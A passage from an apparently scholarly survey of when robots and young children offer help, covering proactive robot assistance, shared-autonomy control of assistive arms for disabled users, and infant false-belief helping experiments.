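Whether to step in also depends on how much the person needs the help. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes 16-month-olds who watched characters try to push boulders up hills, some steeper than others. They preferred the helper who had assisted the character with the harder task. The three-year-olds who chose which rock to move for the kobo did not reliably pick the one that would save it more walking, so judging a helper may be easier than choosing how to help. The failed replication of infants' preference for helpers, which also involved a hill, is a reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat the result with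 16-month-olds.

Help can also be unwelcome because it is not good enough. Warneken reports the psychologist Karen Wynn's objection that small children often fail to give useful help when it matters, and sometimes get in the way of adults who want to finish a job. He replies that this reflects life in wealthy industrial societies. Where families grow or gather their own food, children contribute in small ways from about the age of three, and Maya parents would have to work twice as much without their children and adolescents. His evidence concerns what children contribute over years, so it does not answer Wynn's point about a toddler who gets in the way while trying to help someone cook.

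### On request, in response to trouble, or unasked

An engineer must decide in advance what will prompt a robot to help. A robot that helps on request waits until the person presses a button or speaks. A robot that gives reactive help watches the person and steps in when it detects that they are struggling. Proactive assistance is any help that a robot starts without being asked, and in its purest form the robot does not wait for signs of trouble either.

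*Initiative in robot assistance during collaborative task execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of deciding when a robot should help. Eighteen people worked with a robot on tasks that involved moving objects on a table. In one condition, the person decided when the robot should help. In another, the robot helped when it detected that the person needed it, and in the third it helped whenever it could. The researchers measured the team's performance, how people used the robot and which condition they preferred.

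People worked best with the robot that helped whenever it could, and they rated it highly. But they preferred choosing when the robot helped to having it step in only when they were in trouble. A robot that waits for trouble helps late and still takes the choice away from the person, which may explain why people liked it less. The result supports early help when a person and a robot are moving objects together towards a known goal. A laboratory study of eighteen people can't show that someone would want the same from a robot in their own kitchen, where the goal changes from hour to hour.

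Having to ask for help is also a burden. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) cites household research finding that deciding what needs doing and assigning it is itself work. It also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one that needed constant instruction. Studies of paid domestic work similarly describe the ideal helper as someone who sees what is needed and does it. So a person may want control over when help comes but resent having to direct it.

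### Detecting that someone is stuck

Reactive help depends on recognizing when someone is having difficulty. Baraglia's earlier program does this crudely. It acts once an expected step is long enough overdue, so it cannot distinguish a person who is stuck from one who has stopped to think.

Cameras can pick up signs of struggle other than delay. *Are you Struggling?* (Feng, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents about five hours of video of 73 people joining plumbing pipes, putting up a tent or solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Viewers used a four-point scale to rate how much the person in each short clip seemed to be struggling, and the researchers trained neural networks to predict the ratings. The ratings don't show whether the person wants help, and people working on a puzzle often don't.

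A missed step is easier to detect if the task always has the same few steps. COACH, a system for people with dementia, uses a camera above the sink to track handwashing. Its software estimates which step the person has reached, such as turning on the water or using the soap, and gives a spoken or video prompt if they seem to be stuck or to have skipped a step. If prompts don't work, it can call a caregiver. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues tested it with six people who had moderate to severe dementia, alternating periods with and without the system (*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, 2008).

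With COACH, participants with moderate dementia completed 11% more of the handwashing steps on their own and needed 60% fewer interactions with a caregiver. By clinicians' standards, 78% of the system's actions were correct. Patients used it for a daily task, which is a stronger test than most robots in this field have faced. But only six people took part, and the system never had to work out what they were trying to do, because handwashing has a fixed goal that the designers knew beforehand.

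### Waiting for the scene to change

Two systems published in 2026 try to choose the moment without a fixed list of steps. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, who are a different team from the one behind CASPER, built a robot arm that treats each completed human action as its cue:

1. A camera that measures depth records the height of everything on a table.
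2. When the heights change, the software registers that the person is moving something and waits.
3. When the table has been still for 0.7 seconds and further checks agree, it saves a picture of the new scene beside the picture from before.
4. A vision-language model compares the two pictures and chooses either an action for the arm or no action. Its instructions are to act only if a single next move is plausible.
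5. If the model's reasoning wavers between objects, the robot asks the person which one they mean.

The researchers staged 120 events on a real tabletop and did not recruit outside users. In some, a person added a number block to an unfinished sum, and the robot had to complete it. In others, the person sorted fruit and vegetables onto two mats, and the robot had to place the remaining item. In the rest, the person put down a peeler, and the robot had to bring the potato. The robot did the right thing on its own in 105 events and after a sensible question in another nine, a success rate of 95.0%. All six failures came in the sorting task, where the model could pick the right item but place it outside the mat.

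The timing rule accounts for much of this. When Liu and colleagues removed it and had the software query the model for an action at fixed intervals, the score fell to 31.7% with a query every second and 27.5% with one every two seconds. Pictures taken at fixed intervals often caught the person in the middle of a movement, so the plan was out of date before the arm could carry it out. The robot also did about as well as a version that had been told each task's rule in words, which scored 95.8%.

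Each of those 120 events had exactly one right action, which made the test easier for a robot that has to decide whether to act. Liu and colleagues therefore added 60 events in which no action was right, such as a sum that none of the blocks could complete. The robot moved something anyway in 23.3% of them. The version that knew the rule of the task did so in 50.0%, and a version told only to help with a general aim did so in 40.0%. Instructions seem to make the model more likely to act. The robot's design may also contribute, because once the model's reasoning has arrived at the same object three times in a row, the software fixes that choice and no longer lets the model wait.

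The system is also slow. Its median delay was 8.93 seconds, long enough for most people to put the last lemon on the mat themselves.

### Watching all the time

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, take the opposite approach and have their system, ProAgent, reconsider several times a second whether to step in. A small neural network receives a new view of the scene every 200 milliseconds and decides only whether to respond or stay silent. A larger one follows the same scene and works out what to say or do, so it has already processed the context when the small network signals it to respond.

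The researchers trained the small network on 224,268 sequences cut from 20,258 videos. In many of these sequences, the right choice was to stay silent. Each sequence contained only what a viewer could have seen up to that moment, so the network could not learn from later events.

They then tested the system on Reachy Mini, a small robot, in 60 prepared cases. The robot was given its general responsibilities but not told what would happen. For each case, they had set when help was due and listed the events that should follow. The timing error is the average time between that moment and the robot's help, whether early or late. The completion score is the share of listed events that happened with the right content and the right people or objects. It drops to zero if a required order is broken.

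| Kind of case (20 each) | ProAgent's timing error | Best rival's timing error | ProAgent's completion score | Best rival's completion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance during an activity | 1.28 s | 5.50 s | 0.910 | 0.821 |
| Warning of an error or risk | 1.26 s | 1.62 s | 0.893 | 0.827 |
| Noticing a person's need | 1.98 s | 9.03 s | 0.849 | 0.676 |

The comparison was with general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5. The margin was narrowest for warnings, where the robot can often tell from the danger when to speak, and widest where it had to notice a need. These scores measure whether the robot did what the researchers expected at the expected time, not whether anyone welcomed it.

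Speed explains part of ProAgent's lead. In a test on recorded videos played in real time, three commercial models took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about 1.1. Another test, with 250 questions about when to respond, did not count thinking time. There, the commercial models picked the right moment, to within two seconds, in 71.6% to 80.0% of cases, compared with 57.2% for ProAgent's small network. Most of the network's mistakes were early responses, which occurred in 28.4% of cases. It responded too late in 4.0% and not at all in 10.4%.

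Speed is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues also replaced the trained small network with its untrained original and kept everything else the same. The delay hardly changed, but on the real-time videos, with the system told what to help with, the F1 score fell from 42.4% to 30.5%. F1 combines the share of responses that were well timed with the share of moments needing a response that received one. The best rival scored 36.2%.

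Without that instruction, and knowing only a general role such as cooking assistant, ProAgent scored 33.5% and the best rival 32.0%. Despite the close scores, the rival made 7.65 responses per minute that matched no moment on the researchers' list, or about one every eight seconds, while ProAgent made 0.18, or one every five or six minutes. Some of these responses may have been useful, since the list did not cover every moment when help would have made sense, but few people would tolerate an assistant that spoke up every eight seconds.

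ProAgent can also leave the action to the person. In one recorded scene, someone gets ready to go out, comes back for a forgotten phone and then leaves. A reminder is enough there, so the robot does not have to find or grip anything. Like an infant's pointing, a reminder takes little effort and is easy to ignore.

### Learning a household's habits

In a home, a robot could also prepare for things the person has not started to do. Patel and Chernova define three levels of initiative by what the robot has to work out. At the reactive level, which is narrower than reactive help as defined above, the robot knows the person's goal and how they will pursue it, as on an assembly line. In collaborative proactive assistance it knows only the goal, and in unprompted proactive assistance it knows neither.

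They judge a robot by how much it raises the person's utility, compared with what would have happened without it:

$$\text{benefit} = \big[V(\xi) - V(\xi')\big] - \big[C(\xi) - C(\xi')\big]$$

- $\xi$ is the sequence of events with the robot present, and $\xi'$ is the sequence without it.
- $V$ is the total worth to the person of the goals completed.
- $C$ is the total effort, mainly the person's, because a robot's own effort is usually small enough to ignore.

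The benefit turns negative when the robot's mistakes cost the person more than its successes save.

Researchers usually test such robots against a fixed record of what people did in a day, which cannot show how people react to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead simulated three households over several weeks. One simulated person followed a script and skipped anything the robot had already done. The other used a language model to decide whether to accept, undo or redirect each of the robot's actions.

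Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores above 0.6 (1 is perfect) against the fixed record, but scored 0.216 and 0.002 with the person who could respond. STREAK's mistakes made that person take about 1.6 extra actions for every action in their normal day, because wrong moves changed the scene, which led to more wrong moves.

The researchers' own method, GAP, is more selective about when to act. It learns the order in which a person usually does things and predicts which goal is likely to come next. The robot moves an object only if confidence in the prediction is high enough, the earlier steps for that object are complete, and the person is expected to use it soon. It learns how early it can move an object from whether the person kept or reversed its past moves, and it does not repeat a move the person has just undone.

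| | Person who follows a script | Person who responds to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions saved by GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Actions GAP made harder | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| Actions saved by a robot that knew the future | 51.3% | 44.4% |

A robot that knew exactly what the person would do next still could not save every action, because some follow one another too quickly. GAP saved about 60% as many actions as such a robot could with the scripted person, and about 40% as many with the responsive one. With the scripted person, 80% of its moves were correct for current goals and 64% for future goals, so preparing ahead saved more actions but led to more mistakes.

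No real person took part. The simulation counts every action as equally tiring, and the simulated people keep the goals they started with, so they cannot use the time they save to do something else. They also judge each move only by whether it is useful and, unlike Baraglia's participants, have no wish to decide for themselves when help should come.

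## Sharing control of a robot with the person it helps

In shared autonomy, a person and software move a single robot arm at the same time, whereas the simulated people in Patel and Chernova's households could only react to what the robot had done. Engineers therefore have to decide how much the person and the software should each contribute to each movement.

### Why a joystick makes simple tasks hard

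To pick up a mug, a robot's hand has to move forward, sideways and up, rotate around three axes, and close. That makes seven things to control, but a joystick usually has two axes. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) used a two-axis joystick and an arm with seven joints.

The usual solution is to divide the movements into modes and give the user a button for switching between them. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* describes a typical arrangement. One mode moves the hand in a flat plane, another raises or lowers it and rotates the wrist, and further modes tilt the wrist and work the gripper. If the user lowers the hand and finds it two centimetres too far left, she has to switch back, correct it and switch again. People spend much of their time choosing modes even in simple tasks, and some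 can't easily press the button.

Users can fail in this way at tasks they understand. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries manually steered a robot arm to fetch objects from shelves. Several confused turning the robot's hand sideways with rolling it over, so they needed more time and commands. The gripper also blocked their view of the object. In Belsare and colleagues' study, two of the 18 participants failed to put drinks on a shelf when they steered without help, because they knocked something over or pushed the object out of reach.

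Jeon and colleagues try to make the joystick itself more useful with software that learns from recorded movements which joint movements go together, and assigns those combinations to the joystick's two axes. The effect of a push also changes during the task. While the software has low confidence in its prediction of which piece of food the user wants, pushing left or right moves the arm towards one piece or another. Once its confidence is high, the same push might tilt the fork to cut off a bite. But the arm still reproduces any slip of the user's hand, so the robot also adds movements of its own.

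### Blending two movements

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that one formula covers many earlier ways of adding the robot's movement to the user's:

$$\text{motion} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,P$$

- $U$ is the movement the user asks for.
- $P$ is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it rates as likeliest.
- $\alpha$ is the robot's share, a number from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the robot does).

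Suppose a woman pushes the hand straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot would move it left at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the hand moves ahead at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3.

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the software is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 centimetres, confidence is 0 until the hand comes within 40 centimetres of the mug. It is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10. This measure treats nearness as certainty, which is a mistake when a bottle stands right beside the mug. The software can use the goal's probability instead, which it updates from the joystick as described earlier.

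The designer still has to choose how quickly α rises with confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa call help timid if α levels off before the robot takes full control, and aggressive if the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Belsare and colleagues limit α to 0.8, so the user always keeps some control. If she lets go of the joystick, only the robot's input remains, and the arm keeps moving towards the most likely goal.

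If she pushes left while the robot pushes right equally hard and α is 0.5, the two movements cancel out and the hand stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that she can always free it with a different push, except in two cases. In one, the robot always opposes her directly and α is exactly the value that cancels her push. In the other, the robot has full control and its software keeps it still. The proof shows only that the hand can move. When α is 1, it moves wherever the software takes it.

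### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two styles on eight students. A camera tracked each student's body, and the student controlled the robot's arm by moving their own arm instead of a joystick. The student always had to grasp the farther of two objects. The software predicted that the goal was whichever object was nearer, so it was wrong until the student's arm came closer to the right one. In half of the trials, the researchers gave the software the correct goal. They also varied whether the object was easy to reach.

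A task took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, an object that was hard to reach added 22.9, and aggressive help added 19.4 compared with timid help. Aggressive help may do better in practice, since the software started out wrong in half of the trials. When the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, aggressive help was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that it would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That estimate is rough, because it comes from eight students using one unusual interface, but it gives an idea of how accurate a predictor has to be before a robot should take over readily.

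Students mostly preferred the style that was faster for them (correlation 0.66). On easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, opinions were split, and some chose the slightly slower timid help because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that they were no longer steering. A person's feeling of control is therefore an unreliable guide to how much control they have.

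Students also moved less precisely when the help was aggressive, which made it harder for the software to tell what they wanted. A robot that helps a lot may therefore lose some of the evidence it needs to help well. The longer journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

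### Helping before the goal is known

Blending has a weakness when objects stand close together. The software may not become confident until the hand has nearly arrived, and by then the user has done most of the work. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by not choosing a single goal. Their method, hindsight optimization, gives every possible movement a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{g \in G} P(g)\, Q_g(x, a)$$

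Here $a$ is a movement the robot could make next, and $x$ and $P(g)$ are the scene and the goal probability, as before. $Q_g(x,a)$ is now the lowest cost of reaching $g$ after the robot's movement $a$ instead of after the user's input.

The robot makes the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. The cost also rises as the movement gets further from what the user asked for, so her input affects the choice directly as well as through the probabilities of the goals.

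Suppose a mug stands 40 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand and 10 to the left, and a bottle stands 40 ahead and 10 to the right. Each has a probability of 0.5 of being the object the user wants. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the cost be the distance left to travel, and ignore the user's input for now. The robot can move 10 centimetres or stay where it is.

| Next movement | Left to the mug | Left to the bottle | Expected distance left |
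|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm |
| 10 cm towards the mug | 31.2 cm | 32.7 cm | 32.0 cm |
| 10 cm straight ahead | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm |

Moving straight ahead is best, and it saves nearly 10 centimetres whichever object she wants. A blending system that waits until one goal is more likely than the other would not help here.

The robot can keep helping in this way until the hand is level with the two objects, 10 centimetres from each. If she is equally likely to want either one, moving to the mug leaves an expected distance of 10 centimetres (0 if she wants the mug, 20 if she wants the bottle), the same as staying put, so the robot needs her to indicate a choice. One nudge like those in the earlier example raises the mug's probability to 0.75. Moving to the mug then leaves an expected distance of 0.25 × 20, or 5 centimetres, against 10 for staying, so the robot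 goes to the mug.

The name comes from a shortcut in the calculation. Finding the best movement exactly would take far too much computing, because the software would have to consider everything the user might do later and what it would reveal about her goal. Instead, the software calculates each cost as if the robot were going to learn the goal immediately after this movement. The calculation therefore assigns no value to finding out the goal, so the robot would never move just to see how she reacts, or ask her aloud as CASPER does.

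Blending can also take several possible goals into account. In Jeon and colleagues' system, $P$ is a pull towards every goal, each weighted by its probability, so the arm heads for the middle of several equally likely pieces of food. In the example with the mug and the bottle, it would also go straight ahead. Much of the advantage of hindsight optimization over ordinary blending therefore comes from not committing to a single goal too early. Scoring movements by cost still works better when something is in the way. If a vase stood halfway between the mug and the bottle, an average of positions could lead the arm into it, while a cost that includes collisions would steer the arm around it.

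### Which kind of help people did best with

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimization with blending in a task where people steered a robot to grasp objects. People finished faster and gave less input with hindsight optimization, but their ratings were mixed because some felt they had traded control for speed.

A second task, picking up a bite of food from a plate, was closer to what a disabled person might want from such an arm. It had four conditions: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization (which the researchers call shared autonomy) and full autonomy, in which the robot chose and picked up the bite by itself.

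For 69% of the time in the feeding task, the software's confidence in any one bite was too low for blending to help. Bites on a plate lie close together, so a movement towards one is also a movement towards most of the others. Hindsight optimization can use that time to bring the fork over the plate, as in the example above.

On average, people did better the more of the work the robot did, as we would expect given how hard the joystick is to use. Spearing a bite takes precise alignment in several directions at once. The software can move all the joints together, while a person has to switch through the joystick's modes one at a time. A fully autonomous robot also avoids the hardest part of shared control, guessing which bite the person wants, because it chooses the bite itself.

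Some users disliked that advantage because they wanted to choose what they ate, and full autonomy didn't let them. Time and joystick effort don't measure this loss, since a piece of the wrong food delivered quickly scores as well as the right one. A person who doesn't mind which bite comes next loses nothing by letting the robot choose, so the same system can suit one user and annoy another, or suit one person only on some days.

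Javdani and colleagues also applied hindsight optimization to a person and a robot working side by side, with nobody steering the robot. People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than when they worked with a robot that predicted the goal first and then acted on it.

### What people give up

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's actions are one's own. According to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, earlier work with assistive robots found that giving the robot more autonomy reliably improved success and efficiency but reduced the user's sense of control. The paper adds that most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level of autonomy, so they cannot show how much autonomy a user would want the robot to have.

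Belsare and colleagues found the same trade-off in a study of 18 people from a university campus, whose average age was 25. When participants moved two objects onto pedestals, they finished faster with the camera-based system than with direct control (p = 0.03) and used much less joystick input. Yet equal numbers preferred each system, and one participant had no preference. A majority preferred the camera-based system in the shelving task, where participants used the robot to put away drinks that a teammate kept unloading onto a table.

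| Shelving task, average rating from 1 to 7 | Direct control | Camera-based shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| How in control did you feel? | 6.22 | 4.61 |
| How helpful was the robot? | 2.17 | 6.11 |
| How trustworthy was it? | 4.17 | 5.50 |
| How frustrating was the task? | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Most people seem to have accepted less control in return for help with a tedious job. But three of the 18 participants preferred direct control in every task. On average, they rated it 6.0 for trust and the camera-based system 4.0. They also pushed the joystick harder than the others, although the training had encouraged them to trust the robot when it was doing the right thing. Their preference is lost in an average over all 18, and a robot that sets its share of control by its own confidence would not take it into account.

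### Ten people with spinal cord injuries

Kim and colleagues presented their study at a conference in 2010 and published a longer account as *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012). They recruited ten people who had injured their spinal cords at the neck, on average nearly 17 years earlier. Most could not grasp any of the six test objects without help.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to control the same arm in one of two modes. In manual mode, the user commanded every direction and rotation of the hand. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it. Automatic mode is closer to handing over the task than to blending control, but the user still chooses the object. Once a week for three weeks, participants fetched objects from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor, with an occupational therapist in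 the room. Most used a trackball and a large switch, and one, who had very little arm movement, used speech.

The automatic group worked faster and gave fewer commands. The manual group took significantly longer with the low shelf than with the high one, while the automatic group did about equally well with both. At the end, everyone rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

| Average score (standard deviation) | Automatic | Manual |
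|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
| Average of the three | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

The scores don't strongly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that people were more satisfied with manual control, though other researchers often cite the study for it. If there were five people in each group, the gap of 0.19 is about 0.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it, and the self-esteem scores favor automatic control. No participant tried both modes, so none could say which they liked better. The safer conclusion is that the automatic group was faster but not noticeably more satisfied. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge during manual operation.

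In the automatic group, needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.90), but in the manual group the correlation was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues take this to mean that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. This is plausible, but with groups this small, one or two disappointed users could account for the strong correlation.

Dragan and Srinivasa tried to reconcile this study with another, in which users of a simulated robot preferred to click on a goal and let the software do the rest. They suggest that people welcome autonomy when a task is hard enough that it saves a lot of time, and are divided when both modes take about the same time. Their own results fit that pattern. Kim and colleagues' 2010 report fits it less well, because the automatic mode was clearly quicker and took less effort, yet users did not rate it higher.

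### Trials with disabled users since 2025

The newest evidence on blending from a disabled user comes from one man in *SAPS* (2026), which blends a person's steering with a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. After a study with a larger group, the researchers tested the system with a 40-year-old man who had been paralysed in all four limbs for 20 years. Compared with the group's averages, he rated the workload 49% lower for direct control and 4% higher for the blended system. He preferred to steer by himself.

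The researchers attribute this to his experience. He regularly tries out robot arms as a research participant and rated his skill with joysticks and robots at the top of the scale. They suggest that with more practice, shared autonomy might take someone like him less effort. That may be true, but his preference may also have come from valuing control for its own sake, or from disliking this particular blend. We can't tell which explanation is right from one person's results, but they do show that a disabled person doesn't necessarily need more help with steering.

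*Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) tested a shared-autonomy method that let people leave the robot to work and step in only when they wanted to, including when painting pictures. The researchers report that participants looked relaxed and that some talked to the robot, called Lio, with remarks such as "Oh, sorry Lio". Wheelchair users were strongly engaged in a first exploratory session, but the researchers say that more rigorous tests are needed. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) concerns people with severe motor disabilities who steer with their eyes. Potential users, their families and medical staff gave feedback on the design. People without motor impairments then tried the physical robot, so that test provides little evidence of how well disabled people could use it.

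### What students cannot show

When able-bodied students finish a task faster with a robot's help, it is good evidence that the method works as engineering, but weaker evidence that a person with paralysis would also finish faster. Students can hold a joystick steady for an hour and press a button whenever they like. A user with weak or unsteady hands may produce signals that poorly fit the assumptions about steering that the software uses to infer the user's goal. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people on everyday tasks, partly to find out whether software needs training data from the individual user. Kim and colleagues add that performance varies greatly among disabled people, so even data from one disabled group may not suit the next person.

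Studies of students also can't show how much control matters to someone who depends on others for most physical tasks. A student who finds the robot irritating can put the drink on the shelf by hand. A person who can't might care more than the student does about the robot's speed, or more about doing the job themselves. The available studies have conflicting results and are too small to settle the question.

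A session of less than an hour, like the one in Belsare and colleagues' study, cannot show how preferences change with practice either. Users may come to trust the robot and hand over more, or become skilled and want it to do less, like the man who tested *SAPS*. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have tested much of shared autonomy in laboratories, where they control the conditions and failures have minor consequences. Few robots that handle objects have been used repeatedly in homes, though many people use wheelchair-mounted arms every day.

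Disabled users may also want help with different tasks. *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* surveyed people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys muscle control, and 71% used their arm several times a day. They expected it to help them scratch an itch, wipe away saliva and put on glasses, among other things. The studies of shared control described here mostly involve objects on tables and shelves. A gripper has to move much more precisely near someone's eyes than near a bottle, and the user may want more control than any student asked for.

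## Helping someone who is mistaken or asks for the wrong thing

Software that shares control of a robot arm usually assumes that the user should get whatever she is steering towards. People can be wrong about that. Suppose a man left some biscuits in a red tin, and while he was out someone moved them to a blue one. He pulls at the lid of the red tin, can't open it, and asks for a knife to lever it up. His doctor has told him to eat less sugar. Four things now differ:

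- What he does is pull at the red tin.
- What he asks for is a knife.
- What he wants is the biscuits.
- What would be good for him is something less sweet.

Suppose a man is struggling to open an empty tin that he thinks contains biscuits, and he asks for a knife to open it. The biscuits are in a blue tin. A helper who only looks at what he is trying to do will open the empty tin, and one who only follows his request will pass him a knife he doesn't need. To bring him the blue tin, the helper has to realise that he has a false belief, meaning that he is mistaken about where the biscuits are. A helper who brings him an apple instead is overruling his wish for biscuits.

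### A toy in the other box

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, tested whether toddlers can give the third kind of help. A man put a toy caterpillar into one of two boxes while a child watched, then left to get his keys. A woman invited the child to "play a trick" on him, moved the caterpillar to the other box and locked both boxes. The man came back and pulled twice at the box where he had left the toy. When it didn't open, he sat down between the boxes with a disappointed expression and looked only at the floor and the child's face, so his gaze pointed to neither box.

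If he thinks the caterpillar is in the box he tried, he wants the caterpillar, and the child should get it from the other box. In the control condition he stayed and watched the woman move the toy, then pulled at the same empty box. He can't have been looking for the toy there, so he must have wanted that box open for some other reason, and the child should open it for him. (He bent down to tie his shoes each time the woman locked a box, which explained why he did not know about the pins.)

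| Age | Went to the toy's box when the man had missed the move | Went to the toy's box when he had seen it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.004 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 | < 0.001 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 0.009 |

The 18-month-olds are the most impressive group. If they had simply wanted the toy caterpillar, they would have gone to its box whether or not the man knew where it was. The 16-month-olds may have wanted it, since nearly half of them went to its box even when he knew.

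The children's attempts to tell the man where the toy was fit the same pattern. Seven of the twelve 2½-year-olds in the group where he had missed the move tried to tell him, compared with one in the control group. Another girl told him as he walked in and then opened the box he was pulling at, as if he now knew the truth and must want something else. Buttelmann and colleagues left her out of the analysis because telling him had in effect put her in the other condition.

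Many infants did not help on their own. Among the 18-month-olds, 18 did nothing and another 10 helped only with a parent beside them. Among the 16-month-olds, the numbers were 26 and 22. Including the parent-assisted infants barely changed the results, but the figures still describe the more willing toddlers.

Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the children understood that the man believed the toy was in the box he was struggling to open. A skeptic could say they knew only that he was ignorant of the toy's location, but the researchers reply that ignorance alone gives a child no reason to get the toy. Most children in the control condition opened the box for him, so something must have stopped those in the false-belief condition from doing the same.

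### Did the trick give the answer away?

*Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that does not require children to understand beliefs. The researchers ran the task with 28 children aged 18 to 32 months and also found that children were more likely to help find the toy when the man had missed the move. The evidence was weak, and in the note to their published data they write that it does "not clearly speak against the null-hypothesis" that the two conditions do not differ.

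Their main objection is that when a woman sneaks a toy away behind a man's back, a child can infer that the toy is probably his and that he will want it back. Nothing suggests this when he sits and watches her move it. A child who assumes he has come back for his toy will correct him when he goes to a box without it. To do this, the child needs to know where the toy is, but not where he thinks it is. Priewasser and colleagues call this way of understanding people teleology, meaning that the child explains an action by the facts that would make it sensible, not by the person's mental states.

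Priewasser and colleagues tested the idea by adding a third box, C, that had never held the toy. After the toy had moved from box A to box B in his absence, the man came back and pulled at C. He had no reason to think the toy was there, so they argue that children who work out his goal from his beliefs should conclude that he wants C open for some other reason, as in the original control condition. But most children got him the toy from B. When he had watched the move and then pulled at C, most of them opened C.

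The philosopher Pierre Jacob disputes this in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, a post that Priewasser's team answered in the comments. He makes three points:

- **The trick.** A child can't see the woman's behavior as sneaky without seeing that she means to give the man a false belief. If she had put a new toy in box B while he was out, he would be ignorant of it, but nobody would call that a trick.
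- **The mistake.** A man who pulls at an empty box has no good reason in the facts to do so. Children who explain actions only by facts should therefore find him baffling and not know how to help.
- **Box C.** In the original control condition, the man had chosen box A himself, so he might have had some further use for it. He had no history with C. Children who track beliefs could therefore give up on explaining why he is at C and bring him the toy that they know he has lost.

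Priewasser's team reply that small children love hide-and-seek yet seem unaware that they must keep the other player ignorant, so they can enjoy a trick without understanding it. Going to an empty box is a mistake whatever the man thinks, because the toy isn't there. And if defenders of belief tracking say that children use the man's beliefs when he pulls at box A but something else when he pulls at box C, they need to explain the change.

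Jacob seems right that the three-box experiment does not refute belief tracking. But the original experiment was more ambitious. It aimed to show that children must be tracking beliefs, since they could not otherwise have chosen the right box. Priewasser and colleagues have described another way they could have chosen it, and Jacob's strongest argument against this explanation depends on how an 18-month-old interprets a giggling adult, which nobody knows. It would help to have a version in which the man is out of the room but the woman moves the toy openly, for an ordinary reason such as dusting the box.

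### What is left of the claim

The finding itself is also in doubt. Another laboratory built its own version of the task and gave the false-belief condition to 41 18-month-olds, then to a larger group of 97, with 33 infants in the true-belief condition. Neither experiment reproduced the original result.

The trouble extends to other tests of what infants know about beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that more specific tests have given conflicting results in different research groups. By contrast, Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) write in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind* that the verbal tests for older children, who say where a mistaken person will look, replicate well and agree with one another. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, several of whom ran replications, conclude in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that the question is still open. They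 were replying to a commentary in which Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate defended the infant findings.

Buttelmann (2014) adds some evidence that toddlers can take false beliefs into account when helping, using a task with 18-month-olds in which no object changes location. The infants learned that boxes marked for blocks contained blocks, and then an experimenter reached for one that now held a spoon. If she hasn't seen the spoon, she presumably wants a block. The paper's title claims that 18-month-olds understand false beliefs. But Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy found limits even in 81 two-year-olds, who did well only in tasks that did not require them to grasp aspectuality, the idea that a person can know a thing under one description and not another. For example, someone may know there is a pencil in the box but not that the pencil is also a rattle.

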